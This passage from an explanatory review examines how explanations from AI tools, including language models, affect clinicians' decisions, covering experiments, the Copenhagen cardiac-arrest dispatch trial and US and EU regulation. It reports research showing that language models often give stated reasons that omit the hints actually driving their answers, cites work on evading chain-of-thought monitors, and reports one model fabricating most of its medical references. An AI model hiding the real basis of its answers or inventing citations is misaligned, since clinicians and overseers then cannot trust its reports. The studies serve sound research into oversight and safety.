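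This reply identifies a gap in testing but does not show that explanations fill it. Jabbour and colleagues created the kind of failure Cinà and colleagues have in mind, and heatmaps gave clinicians little protection against it. Cinà and colleagues expect more from explanations of tabular data, but the feature lists in the antidepressant experiment did not help clinicians resist bad advice either. The best support for the reply comes from experiments with explanations that encourage clinicians to compare alternatives, such as the arguments for and against a diagnosis, but those experiments were very small.

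Developers have had more success than clinicians in using explanations to find faults. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined networks that appeared to detect Covid-19 on chest x-rays very accurately. Heatmaps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images, which differed between the collections that supplied the Covid-19 and healthy cases. The networks had partly learned to recognise the source of an image, and they did much worse on x-rays from other hospitals. The researchers could take their time, study many images and confirm their suspicion on new data, which a doctor with one x-ray and a waiting patient cannot do.

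Even developers usually need some idea of what they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on artificial flaws in images and checked whether explanations revealed this reliance. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know about the flaw in advance, especially when the flaw, such as a blurred background, was hard to see.

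In clinical use, an explanation is most likely to expose an error when it names something the clinician can check and interpret. A doctor who reads that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia has a medical reason to doubt the prediction. The Danish psychologists who had overlooked a reported phobia could go back to the questionnaire and find it, though the error there was their own, not the model's. Jabbour's participants had a harder task with the model that relied on age, because a patient's age has no single location on a chest x-ray for a heatmap to highlight.

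## What changes when the tool gives its reasons in fluent language?

A language model can mention factors that a heatmap cannot show, such as a patient's age. It can also compare two diagnoses, answer follow-up questions and cite a guideline, much as a human consultant would. The physicians who rated explanations so highly in 1981 might have considered this ideal. But the reasons a language model gives may be unrelated to how it reached its answer, which is usually not the case for a consultant.

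### Where the reasons come from

A language model produces text one short piece at a time, each time calculating what is likely to come next given all the text so far. Its training favours explanations that resemble good human ones, but no step in the process compares an explanation with the calculation that produced the answer.

If a doctor receives a diagnosis from a model and then asks for reasons, the diagnosis is already part of the text that the model continues, so the reasons can't have influenced it. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model calculates its answer partly from these steps, so they can influence it, but the answer may also depend on something the steps leave out.

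A feature attribution, by contrast, is calculated from the model itself. In the sepsis example, lactate contributed +1.5 because the formula added 1.5. If a software fault had set the weight of lactate to zero, a correct attribution would have shown zero. A language model given only the patient's record and the score would probably still have cited the raised lactate, because medical texts associate lactate with sepsis.

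Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons are the ones behind its answer by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, made A the correct option in every sample question. Two models of the time then often switched to A and gave other reasons for choosing it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on models that write a chain of thought. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. The written steps seem to reveal more when a model cannot solve the task without them, as Emmons, Jenner and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). None of these experiments concerned decisions about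 patients, and newer models may behave differently.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products show users only a summary of the chain of thought, sometimes written by a second, smaller model. They want developers and users to stop asking models for reasons of this kind. They argue that text in the form of human reasoning leads people to see the system as something that reasons, and that people who also believe it knows more than they do will then defer to it. Their argument is theoretical, and they do not claim that a chain of thought always increases deference.

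### One experiment, two kinds of reader

The most direct test is the skin disease study that HospiMedica reported on, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) first asked 623 lay people to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the help of a neural network, which diagnosed ten of them correctly. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the network's diagnosis and confidence either alone or with a heatmap, three similar images or written reasons.

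GPT-4V, an early language model that could process images, wrote the reasons but had no part in the diagnosis. The researchers gave it the photograph and the network's diagnosis, right or wrong, and instructed it to explain that diagnosis. The reasons could therefore describe the mole, but not how the network had reached its answer.

| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Change over all images |
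|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written reasons | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written reasons produced the largest gain when the network was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. They look best in the last column because the network was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people had reacted the same way to a network that was right only half the time, written reasons would have lowered their accuracy by almost 4 points, and the diagnosis alone would have lowered it by 3. The overall differences between the formats could be due to chance, but written reasons did more harm than the diagnosis alone when the network was wrong, and that difference was statistically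 significant.

GPT-4V applied real criteria to ambiguous features of a mole more often than it invented features, which was rare. When the network mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, for instance, GPT-4V's explanation was that one half did not match the other. Participants had just read a tutorial on the standard melanoma checklist, which begins with asymmetry, and the researchers had told GPT-4V to follow the same checklist. Its reasons would have matched what participants had just learned, which probably made the reasons more convincing.

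Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options or any information about the patient. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Wrong predictions from the AI hardly affected their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw, and the researchers conclude that the physicians were resilient to its errors.

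This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. If they were right about 11.5% of the images that the AI got wrong, following the AI every time could have lowered their accuracy on those images by at most 11.5 points. The lay people started at about 70%, so their accuracy could have dropped much more.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, and the students did rely on the AI more. But the measure of deference has a similar flaw. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave no right answers for images the AI got wrong. Each physician saw about two or three such images. Someone who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each image would still miss them all, and so count as deferential, 69% to 78% of the time. The measure therefore partly reflects people's skill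 at the task. Experience probably still helped, but the study cannot show how much.

HospiMedica and Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, both report that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Physicians improved about 8 percentage points less with written reasons than with the prediction alone, but this difference could be due to chance. Written reasons did give physicians a better sense of when they might be wrong, as their confidence matched their accuracy more closely than it did without the AI.

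The order of presentation may matter too. The share of physicians classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis and written reasons before giving their own answer. With about 19 physicians in each group, that is a difference of roughly four people. Final accuracy was about the same in either order. The abstract of the final version, as listed by Stanford University, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

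### Checking a reason against knowledge

In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, Xu explains why experience should protect people. Experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, but people with less experience have little to compare it with, so they may treat it as a further reason to believe the diagnosis.

Bayes' rule shows why this is a mistake. A plausible explanation is evidence for a diagnosis only if right diagnoses come with plausible explanations more often than wrong ones do. A language model that must justify whatever diagnosis it is given can nearly always write some justification. Suppose its reasons sound plausible for 95% of right diagnoses and 90% of wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or 1.06. If the tool is right 80% of the time, plausible reasons should raise a reader's confidence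 only from 80% to 81%.

A dermatologist can do more than judge how the text sounds. She can look at the mole and ask whether its border is really irregular, and whether harmless moles often have such borders. Suppose the reasons survive this check for 90% of right diagnoses and 40% of wrong ones:

| | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the diagnosis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading the reasons | | 80% |
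| The reasons sound plausible | 1.06 | 81% |
| The reasons survive an expert's check | 2.25 | 90% |
| The reasons fail an expert's check | 0.17 | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they show how the same paragraph can be useful to one reader and almost worthless to another. Lay people may react to plausible text as if it had passed the expert's check. Written reasons are especially risky because they hide the oddities that might warn a reader. Even a beginner would notice something wrong with a heatmap over an empty corner of the image, but could read a fluent paragraph about the wrong disease without suspecting an error.

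A doctor's knowledge also has to cover the specific question. A family doctor may be able to check a claim about eczema but not one about a rare skin lymphoma. A specialist who is too busy to look at a mole again can judge the text only by how it sounds, as a lay person would. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study among its sources that had tested this directly.

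### Physicians with a chatbot

Physicians in Xu's experiment saw a short list of reasons, but many doctors now type questions into a general chatbot. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US physicians to work through written cases using either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Graders scored the diagnoses they considered, the evidence they gave for and against each, and the next steps they proposed.

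*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the results sobering. Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Evidently, many physicians with access to the model either didn't get its best answers or didn't accept them. Fluent reasons are therefore not enough to make doctors defer to the model, even when deferring would improve their answers.

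*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial, which found a benefit. In it, 92 physicians worked on cases about treatment and other decisions that follow a diagnosis. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. The physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

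Training may increase the benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Those who could use a language model scored more than 25 percentage points higher than those who could not. But the physicians without the model scored about 43%, far below the American physicians in the first trial, who solved different cases. The physicians in Pakistan had more room to improve, so the course may not explain the larger benefit.

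The model's advice in these trials was mostly good. Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when some of it is wrong in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025). They recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. The graders did not know each physician's group, according to the trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*.

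The physicians given unaltered recommendations scored about 85%, and those given altered ones scored 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the loss came entirely from the three cases with errors, the second group scored about 28 points lower on each of them. These physicians had the training, could use other sources, and were not required to read the recommendations.

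Half of the recommendations in that group were wrong, so the overall loss would be smaller with a model that makes fewer errors. The trial was also small, with results for 44 physicians. Most importantly, neither Qazi nor Goh compared a model's answer alone with the same answer plus reasons. Their trials measure the effect of good and bad advice, and only Xu's experiment isolates the effect of adding written reasons.

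### Asking the explanation a question

A language model can also give users access to an explanation without writing it. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) built a chat assistant for a small decision tree that predicts heart disease. When a user asks which factors mattered most for patient 42, the language model translates the question into a command. Ordinary software then computes the SHAP values and displays them in a fixed template. The language model never receives these values, so it can't misreport them. This design also keeps the patient's record away from the company that runs the language model.

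The language model can still issue the wrong command. Barbu and colleagues tested six models on 343 requests and comments. The best model issued the right command, or correctly issued none, in 90% of cases, and the worst did so in 72%. When users did not specify a patient, two of the models sometimes picked patient 0 or patient 1 without telling them, so a clinician could receive a faithful explanation of a prediction about the wrong patient.

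The researchers compared the chat assistant with a standard dashboard that offered the same explanations in tabs, charts and sliders. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five after quality checks. Most of the remaining five were students. When asked which factor had contributed most to a particular patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the assistant, and none did with the dashboard. Using the dashboard, all five mistook a global explanation for a local one and gave the factor that mattered most across all patients, which was displayed next to the individual result.

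The chat interface confused one participant, who was asked to describe the model and described the language model instead of the decision tree that made the predictions. The dashboard kept the two separate and let people see everything at once. All three participants whom the researchers interviewed wanted the two interfaces combined. The study had only five participants, too few to settle which interface is better, and it did not test whether either one helped them notice a wrong prediction.

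*Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined wrong predictions in a simulated diagnostic chat. Twenty-two general practitioners each diagnosed 40 patients with lung conditions that are easy to confuse, such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The doctors had up to 90 seconds with each patient's information before the AI's suggestion appeared. The system explained its suggestion with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. In half of the sessions, the researchers made its suggestions wrong more often.

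The format made no significant difference to how accurately the doctors diagnosed patients, but they trusted highlighted text most and liked it best. The researchers had expected them to trust it least. The doctors found decision trees the least tiring and took longest with flowcharts.

The doctors made too few mistakes for the study to rule out a real difference in accuracy between formats. They were right 97.5% of the time when the AI was more reliable and 95.5% when it was less reliable, which amounts to about 31 mistakes in 880 decisions, or roughly eight for each format. The high scores suggest that doctors can stay accurate despite a fair amount of wrong advice when they have studied a case first and have only three answers to choose from.

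### References a clinician can check

A citation is useful even if it has nothing to do with how the model arrived at its answer. If a tool advises against tetracycline for a young child and cites a guideline, the doctor can open the guideline and read that the drug stains growing teeth. This is the medical reason that MYCIN could not give. The doctor doesn't have to trust the tool, because the guideline supports the advice independently.

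To rely on a citation, the clinician has to confirm that the source exists, that it supports the sentence it follows, and that it applies to the patient. With a link, the first check takes seconds, but the second takes some reading and the third takes medical judgement. Even then, the clinician has checked only the sources the tool selected. A tool can cite a genuine trial in support of a poor recommendation and omit three others that contradict it.

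*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether physicians' satisfaction reflects the quality of citations. Five physicians at an Israeli hospital put 25 questions about their own patients to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a tool designed for medicine. They then submitted 25 more questions and rated answers from the same three models and a human researcher, without knowing the source of each answer.

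Of the 1,344 references in the models' answers, 298 did not exist. Almost all of these came from o1, where 65% of references were fabricated, compared with none from OpenEvidence. The physicians were about equally satisfied either way. They gave the models' answers a median rating of 4 out of 5, and their ratings were only weakly and inconsistently related to the quality of the references.

The study did not measure whether the medical advice was correct, so it doesn't show that physicians were satisfied with wrong answers. An answer with a fabricated reference can still be right. The physicians also had less reason than usual to look anything up, because the ethics board did not allow them to use the answers in treatment. They still noticed some differences in quality. Without knowing the source, they rated the human researcher's answers as more reliable and clearer than the models', though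 the overall scores did not differ significantly. Some of the authors work for the study's sponsor.

Tools that search for sources before they answer are less likely to invent them, but a real source may not support the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support in the sources it cited. A citation protects the patient only if somebody opens it, and readers seldom do. Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to a source, though doctors presumably check more often when a patient's treatment depends on it.

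### Language models in working clinics

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models for diagnosis have used written cases instead of live consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. To check whether specialists simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had its help from those of doctors who did not, and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans.

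The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot. It is equally consistent with the doctors having paid the chatbot little attention. Even if the notes look similar on average, a wrong assessment could also have changed the decision for a few patients.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' errors with and without a tool called AI Consult, across almost 40,000 patient visits to 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. AI Consult used GPT-4o to review the clinician's notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red light with written comments. Clinicians could ignore a yellow light but had to open the comments behind a red one. They saw this feedback after recording their own findings or plans, which is the order that Xu and colleagues recommend.

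Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Over time, these clinicians also triggered fewer red lights in the first place, so they may have learned from the comments. Their patients were not significantly more likely to recover, and about 4% in each group later reported feeling no better. Staff of OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, took part in the study.

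The benefit depended on both the software and Penda's efforts to coach its clinicians and encourage them to respond to the warnings. The study compared clinicians who had the whole tool with clinicians who had none of it, so some of the improvement may have come from the red light alone, which prompted clinicians to look again before they had read any reasons.

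## Is a tool that gives no reasons still supporting a decision?

Unlike the clinicians in Nairobi, who could open the comments behind a red light, the emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen got only an alert. Their case is a good test of what an alert without reasons contributes to a decision, because one team tried the tool in a randomised trial and another worked out how explanations might have changed its role.

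### The Copenhagen trial

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics. While they questioned a caller, a neural network processed the conversation and every second recalculated the probability that the patient's heart had stopped. If it passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Speed matters in these calls because the caller has to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives. A patient who goes 15 minutes without them is unlikely to survive.

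The network processed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,847 as suspected arrests. The researchers randomised 5,242 of these, so that dispatchers saw the alert in about half and the software hid it in the rest. The researchers then excluded false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which somebody had already begun chest compressions, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

| | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert hidden (336 calls) |
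|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant (P = .15 for recognition). Yet across all the calls it processed, the network detected 85.0% of arrests, while the dispatchers detected 77.5%. If the dispatchers who saw alerts had acted on every one, they would have recognised 22 more arrests, and recognised the others about 20 seconds sooner.

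Dispatchers in the trial had little room to improve. The trial counted only arrests that the network had flagged, and these were probably the clearer ones, since dispatchers recognised 90.5% of them without help. Following every alert could therefore have raised recognition by at most 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had planned the size of the trial around a difference of 10. If the alerts had led dispatchers to recognise half of the arrests they would otherwise have missed, a trial of this size would have had only about a 65% chance of detecting the improvement.

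The timing is better evidence that the alerts changed little. On average, dispatchers recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a hidden alert would have appeared. But the same dispatchers took both kinds of call, so they may have learned from the alerts and applied the lesson to calls without them.

The lack of reasons may explain why dispatchers did not comply, but the trial did not test this, because no dispatcher received an alert with an explanation. Blomberg and colleagues suspect other causes: they regret not training the dispatchers more, and they want a network that raises fewer false alarms.

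### Why a dispatcher might ignore an alert

The false alarms alone could explain much of the dispatchers' behaviour. Of the 169,049 calls, 1,110 concerned a cardiac arrest. With a sensitivity of 85.0%, the network would flag about 944 of these. With a specificity of 97.4%, it would also flag 2.6% of the remaining 167,939 calls, or about 4,366. Its positive predictive value is therefore 17.8% (944 of 5,310 alerts). When the dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. A network with the same sensitivity and the dispatchers' specificity of 99.6% would have been right in about 58% of its alerts.

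Alerts were less likely to be right in the calls where they could have made a difference, which were mainly those where the dispatcher did not already suspect an arrest. Among the randomised calls, dispatchers failed to recognise 54 arrests that the network had flagged. They also answered 1,519 of the false alerts with less than the full response to a cardiac arrest, which includes a vehicle staffed by a physician. So when a dispatcher who had heard the conversation did not think the patient's heart had stopped, an alert was right in roughly 54 of 1,573 calls, or 3.4%. This is an approximation, because recognising an arrest is not quite the same as sending the full response.

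A dispatcher who disbelieved such an alert was nearly always right, but ignoring it may still have been a mistake. The odds of an arrest were about 1 to 28, so by Agarwal and colleagues' rule for weighing harms, ignoring the alert was better only if a missed arrest is less than 28 times as harmful as an unnecessary full response. Most people would probably say that a missed arrest, which is likely to end in death, is much more harmful than that. Following every alert would have raised the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%, and each unnecessary trip could delay help for somebody else.

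According to Amann and colleagues (2022), the protocol told dispatchers to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Repeating the question takes seconds and, unlike sending an ambulance, takes nothing away from other patients. Blomberg and colleagues describe a stricter instruction, under which a dispatcher who accepted an alert had to send the ambulance and the physician immediately. How reasonable it was to ignore an alert depends on which of these instructions the dispatchers had in mind.

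### The tool with and without explanations

Amann and colleagues imagined two ways of developing the tool further. Several members of Blomberg's team took part in the workshops behind this analysis, along with ethicists, lawyers and computer scientists.

If the tool remains a black box, its performance is the only argument for using it, so the developers have to prove it in rigorous trials. They must show that the network works for every dialect and accent in Denmark, including those of minorities, because a dispatcher cannot tell when it has misinterpreted a caller's words. If they cannot collect enough examples of an accent, the network should at least detect speech it cannot process reliably, alert the dispatcher and make no prediction.

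A trial of a black-box tool also depends on dispatchers trusting the tool enough to act on it, but the best reason to trust it would be a successful trial. Amann and colleagues suggest addressing this with a course for dispatchers before the trial, designed with the dispatchers' help. It would cover how the tool works, what its accuracy figures mean in practice and what to do when an alert appears.

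The developers could add explanations by using LIME or a similar method to highlight the words in the conversation that contributed most to an alert. A dispatcher might then notice that a remark dismissed a minute earlier had become important, or that the alert rested on an irrelevant phrase. Amann and colleagues compare the tool with explanations to a second dispatcher who offers an opinion and some reasons for it. But a company owns the network, which limits access to it, and the highlighted words could misrepresent what the network did. The developers would have to validate the explanations as well as the predictions, and dispatchers would have to absorb the explanations in seconds.

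Amann and colleagues interpret the comparison using three categories from Germany's Data Ethics Commission. In an algorithm-based decision, a person decides with information from a tool. In an algorithm-driven decision, a person still decides, but the tool leaves very little choice. In an algorithm-determined decision, no person intervenes. Amann and colleagues argue that the Copenhagen tool without explanations is closest to algorithm-driven, because a dispatcher who disagrees with it can only comply or refuse, with no grounds to justify either. With validated explanations, they argue, the same tool would become decision support, so whether some products count as decision support depends on their explanations.

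### Does an explanation decide the tool's role?

The urine dipstick is an awkward case for this argument. It changes colour without giving reasons for the individual result, yet the Danish physicians whom Huang and colleagues studied combined it with their own judgement fairly well. They knew roughly how often it was wrong and could weigh the result against the patient's symptoms, which was enough for the dipstick to support their decisions.

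The dispatchers could have used an alert in the same way. They had their own impression of the call, could question the caller further, and could have learned that about one alert in five was true. If they treated an alert as a reason to ask about breathing again, it would inform their decision without dictating it. The display could also have offered more than a yes or no without explaining anything. The network calculated a probability every second, so the screen could have shown how far the figure was above the threshold. Amann and colleagues themselves mention confidence estimates as an alternative safeguard.

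Highlighted words might also help, but only to a limited extent. Suppose, as an invented example, that the words look convincing for 90% of true alerts and 30% of false ones. By Bayes' rule, for a dispatcher who does not suspect an arrest, convincing words would raise the chance of one from 3.4% to about 10%, and unconvincing words would lower it to about 0.5%. That would be a good guide to which callers to question again, but nine out of ten convincing alerts would still be false. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians saw heatmaps and still followed a badly biased model, so an explanation does not ensure that people can use it to disagree.

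Amann and colleagues' argument is more persuasive where the user has no other evidence and no time to get any. The doctors who treated the invented Lyndsay syndrome had only a label to go on, and they largely followed it. A radiologist whose tool reports a pattern no human can see is in a similar position. In that position, an explanation may be a clinician's only means of forming a separate view. A tool's role seems to depend on whether the user can check its output, and an explanation is one of several ways to do so.

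Amann and colleagues do not propose a rule for all tools. They want developers to assess each tool individually, and give five questions for doing so. Their analysis suggests these answers for Copenhagen:

| Question | Answer for the Copenhagen tool |
|---|---|
| Is an explanation technically feasible? | Probably, by highlighting words, though a company owns the network |
| How well validated are the explanations? | Not at all, since the tool has none yet |
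| In what context do people use the tool? | Emergency calls, where seconds count |
| What role should it have in the decision? | Support for a dispatcher, who remains responsible |
| Who are its main users? | Dispatchers, who rarely have to explain their decisions to anyone |

The last question matters more in a clinic, where a doctor may need to pass the tool's reasons on to a patient or a colleague. The list doesn't weight its questions, so two assessors could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether the tool needs explanations. It also omits how often an alert is true and whether the user has another quick way to check it, both of which were important in Copenhagen.

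### Where the law draws the line

Amann and colleagues warn against a law that would require explainability in every tool. US law instead uses something close to their distinction to decide which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees as a medical device. Since 2016, decision support software has fallen outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's current interpretation of these conditions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in January to replace a 2022 version.

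The first three conditions are that the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an ECG tracing, must work with ordinary medical information, and must give recommendations to a health professional without directing the decision. The fourth is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on it.

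FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation by its staff, lists what developers should provide to meet the fourth condition: the software's purpose and users, the inputs it needs, and a plain-language description of how they developed and tested the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing value. Most of this is general information about the tool, much like what Mingels's Dutch clinicians requested. The full text of the guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), adds that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the individual patient. This is easy to show for a short points score but not for a large neural network.

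These are recommendations, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. Developers found the 2022 version hard to follow. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* describes the disclosures that version seemed to require as "virtually impossible to meet". The 2026 version recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and avoiding overloading the reader.

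FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. It also expects automation bias to increase under time pressure. Software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a device. This would apply even to the four-input sepsis formula from earlier, which anyone can work out by hand. An alert for cardiac arrest would presumably be a device too, with or without highlighted words.

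Amann and colleagues hoped that explanations would turn the kind of emergency alert they studied into decision support, whereas FDA assumes that nobody in an emergency has time to use explanations. The experiments reported so far give FDA's caution some support. But the FDA Law Blog points out that developers don't know where the line falls between software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease, which can escape enforcement, and software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, which cannot.

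A tool that fails the conditions is still lawful, but it comes under FDA's oversight, so the regulator examines what the clinician cannot. The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so the software does not become a device because a clinician never reads the basis of a recommendation. FDA mentions user testing only as something developers may need in some cases.

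The European Union's AI Act places duties on tools that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires such a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that allows human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override an output. Neither article explicitly requires a reason for every output, so an alert that gives no reasons might comply if it had good instructions and a dispatcher was free to ignore it.

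These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, the National Law Review reports. According to a table by the Luxembourg industry federation FEDIL, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI in medical devices has until 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Act's list of stand-alone systems includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, so the December 2027 date could apply to a tool like Copenhagen's unless it counts as a medical device. The rules for devices may also change before they take effect. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a European Commission proposal to make the existing medical device law the main framework for AI in these devices.

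### Is the clinician a good safeguard?

Both legal systems rely, at least for some tools, on a person who can recognise bad advice and reject it. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Price's reasons for doubting that clinicians can do this. Many know little about AI, they are prone to automation bias, and they work in a rushed system that leaves little time for careful checks, especially where money is short. Medical schools can teach the general principles of AI, but that will not give clinicians more time to check its advice.

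*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that the arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's result may lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and taking the blame if the tool turns out to be right. The doctor is formally free to disagree, but doing so takes more work and carries more risk than agreeing.

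Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that AI working alone is likely to provide better care than physicians with or without AI. They limit the claim to five tasks: collecting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. Once AI is consistently better than physicians at such a task, they write, a physician who corrects it will probably make the results worse.

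To see how this could happen, suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions, and a clinician overrides half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones.

| Tool's accuracy alone | Errors the clinician corrects, per 100 patients | Errors the clinician introduces | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 | 7 | 78% |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 82% |
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 86% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 9.9 | 89.6% |

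The clinician is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in every row. The clinician's check becomes harmful once the tool's accuracy exceeds 83%, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to wrongly override. To improve on a tool that is right 99% of the time, a clinician would have to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one.

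The calculation assumes that clinicians go on overriding a tenth of right answers however good the tool becomes, but they could learn to override fewer. If they intervened only when an answer was plainly absurd, they might override 20% of wrong answers and 0.1% of right ones, which would still slightly improve a tool that is 99% accurate. Amann and colleagues similarly suggested that the best results in Copenhagen would probably come from dispatchers who usually followed the network and watched for gross errors. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, although preventing one fatal dose may justify a number of unnecessary blood tests.

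### The evidence for removing the clinician

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out the evidence that Emanuel and colleagues use. The most general evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved the results when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results significantly worse when the AI alone did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. This agrees with the first trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians who could consult it.

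Other studies have measured how well AI performs alone. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians who worked on 302 of them. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access they would normally have. In a 2023 trial, people with diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. More frequent contact with patients may explain part of that difference.

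*From de-skilling to up-skilling*, a 2026 paper, supports the opposite view, citing a review in which teams of physicians and AI outperformed either one working independently. The meta-analysis suggests that both findings could be true, because a team's advantage depends on whether the person or the AI is stronger alone. As AI improves, older evidence in favour of teams becomes a less reliable guide. But the experiments usually paired people with tools they had little or no experience of using, so they do not show how good a practised team could become.

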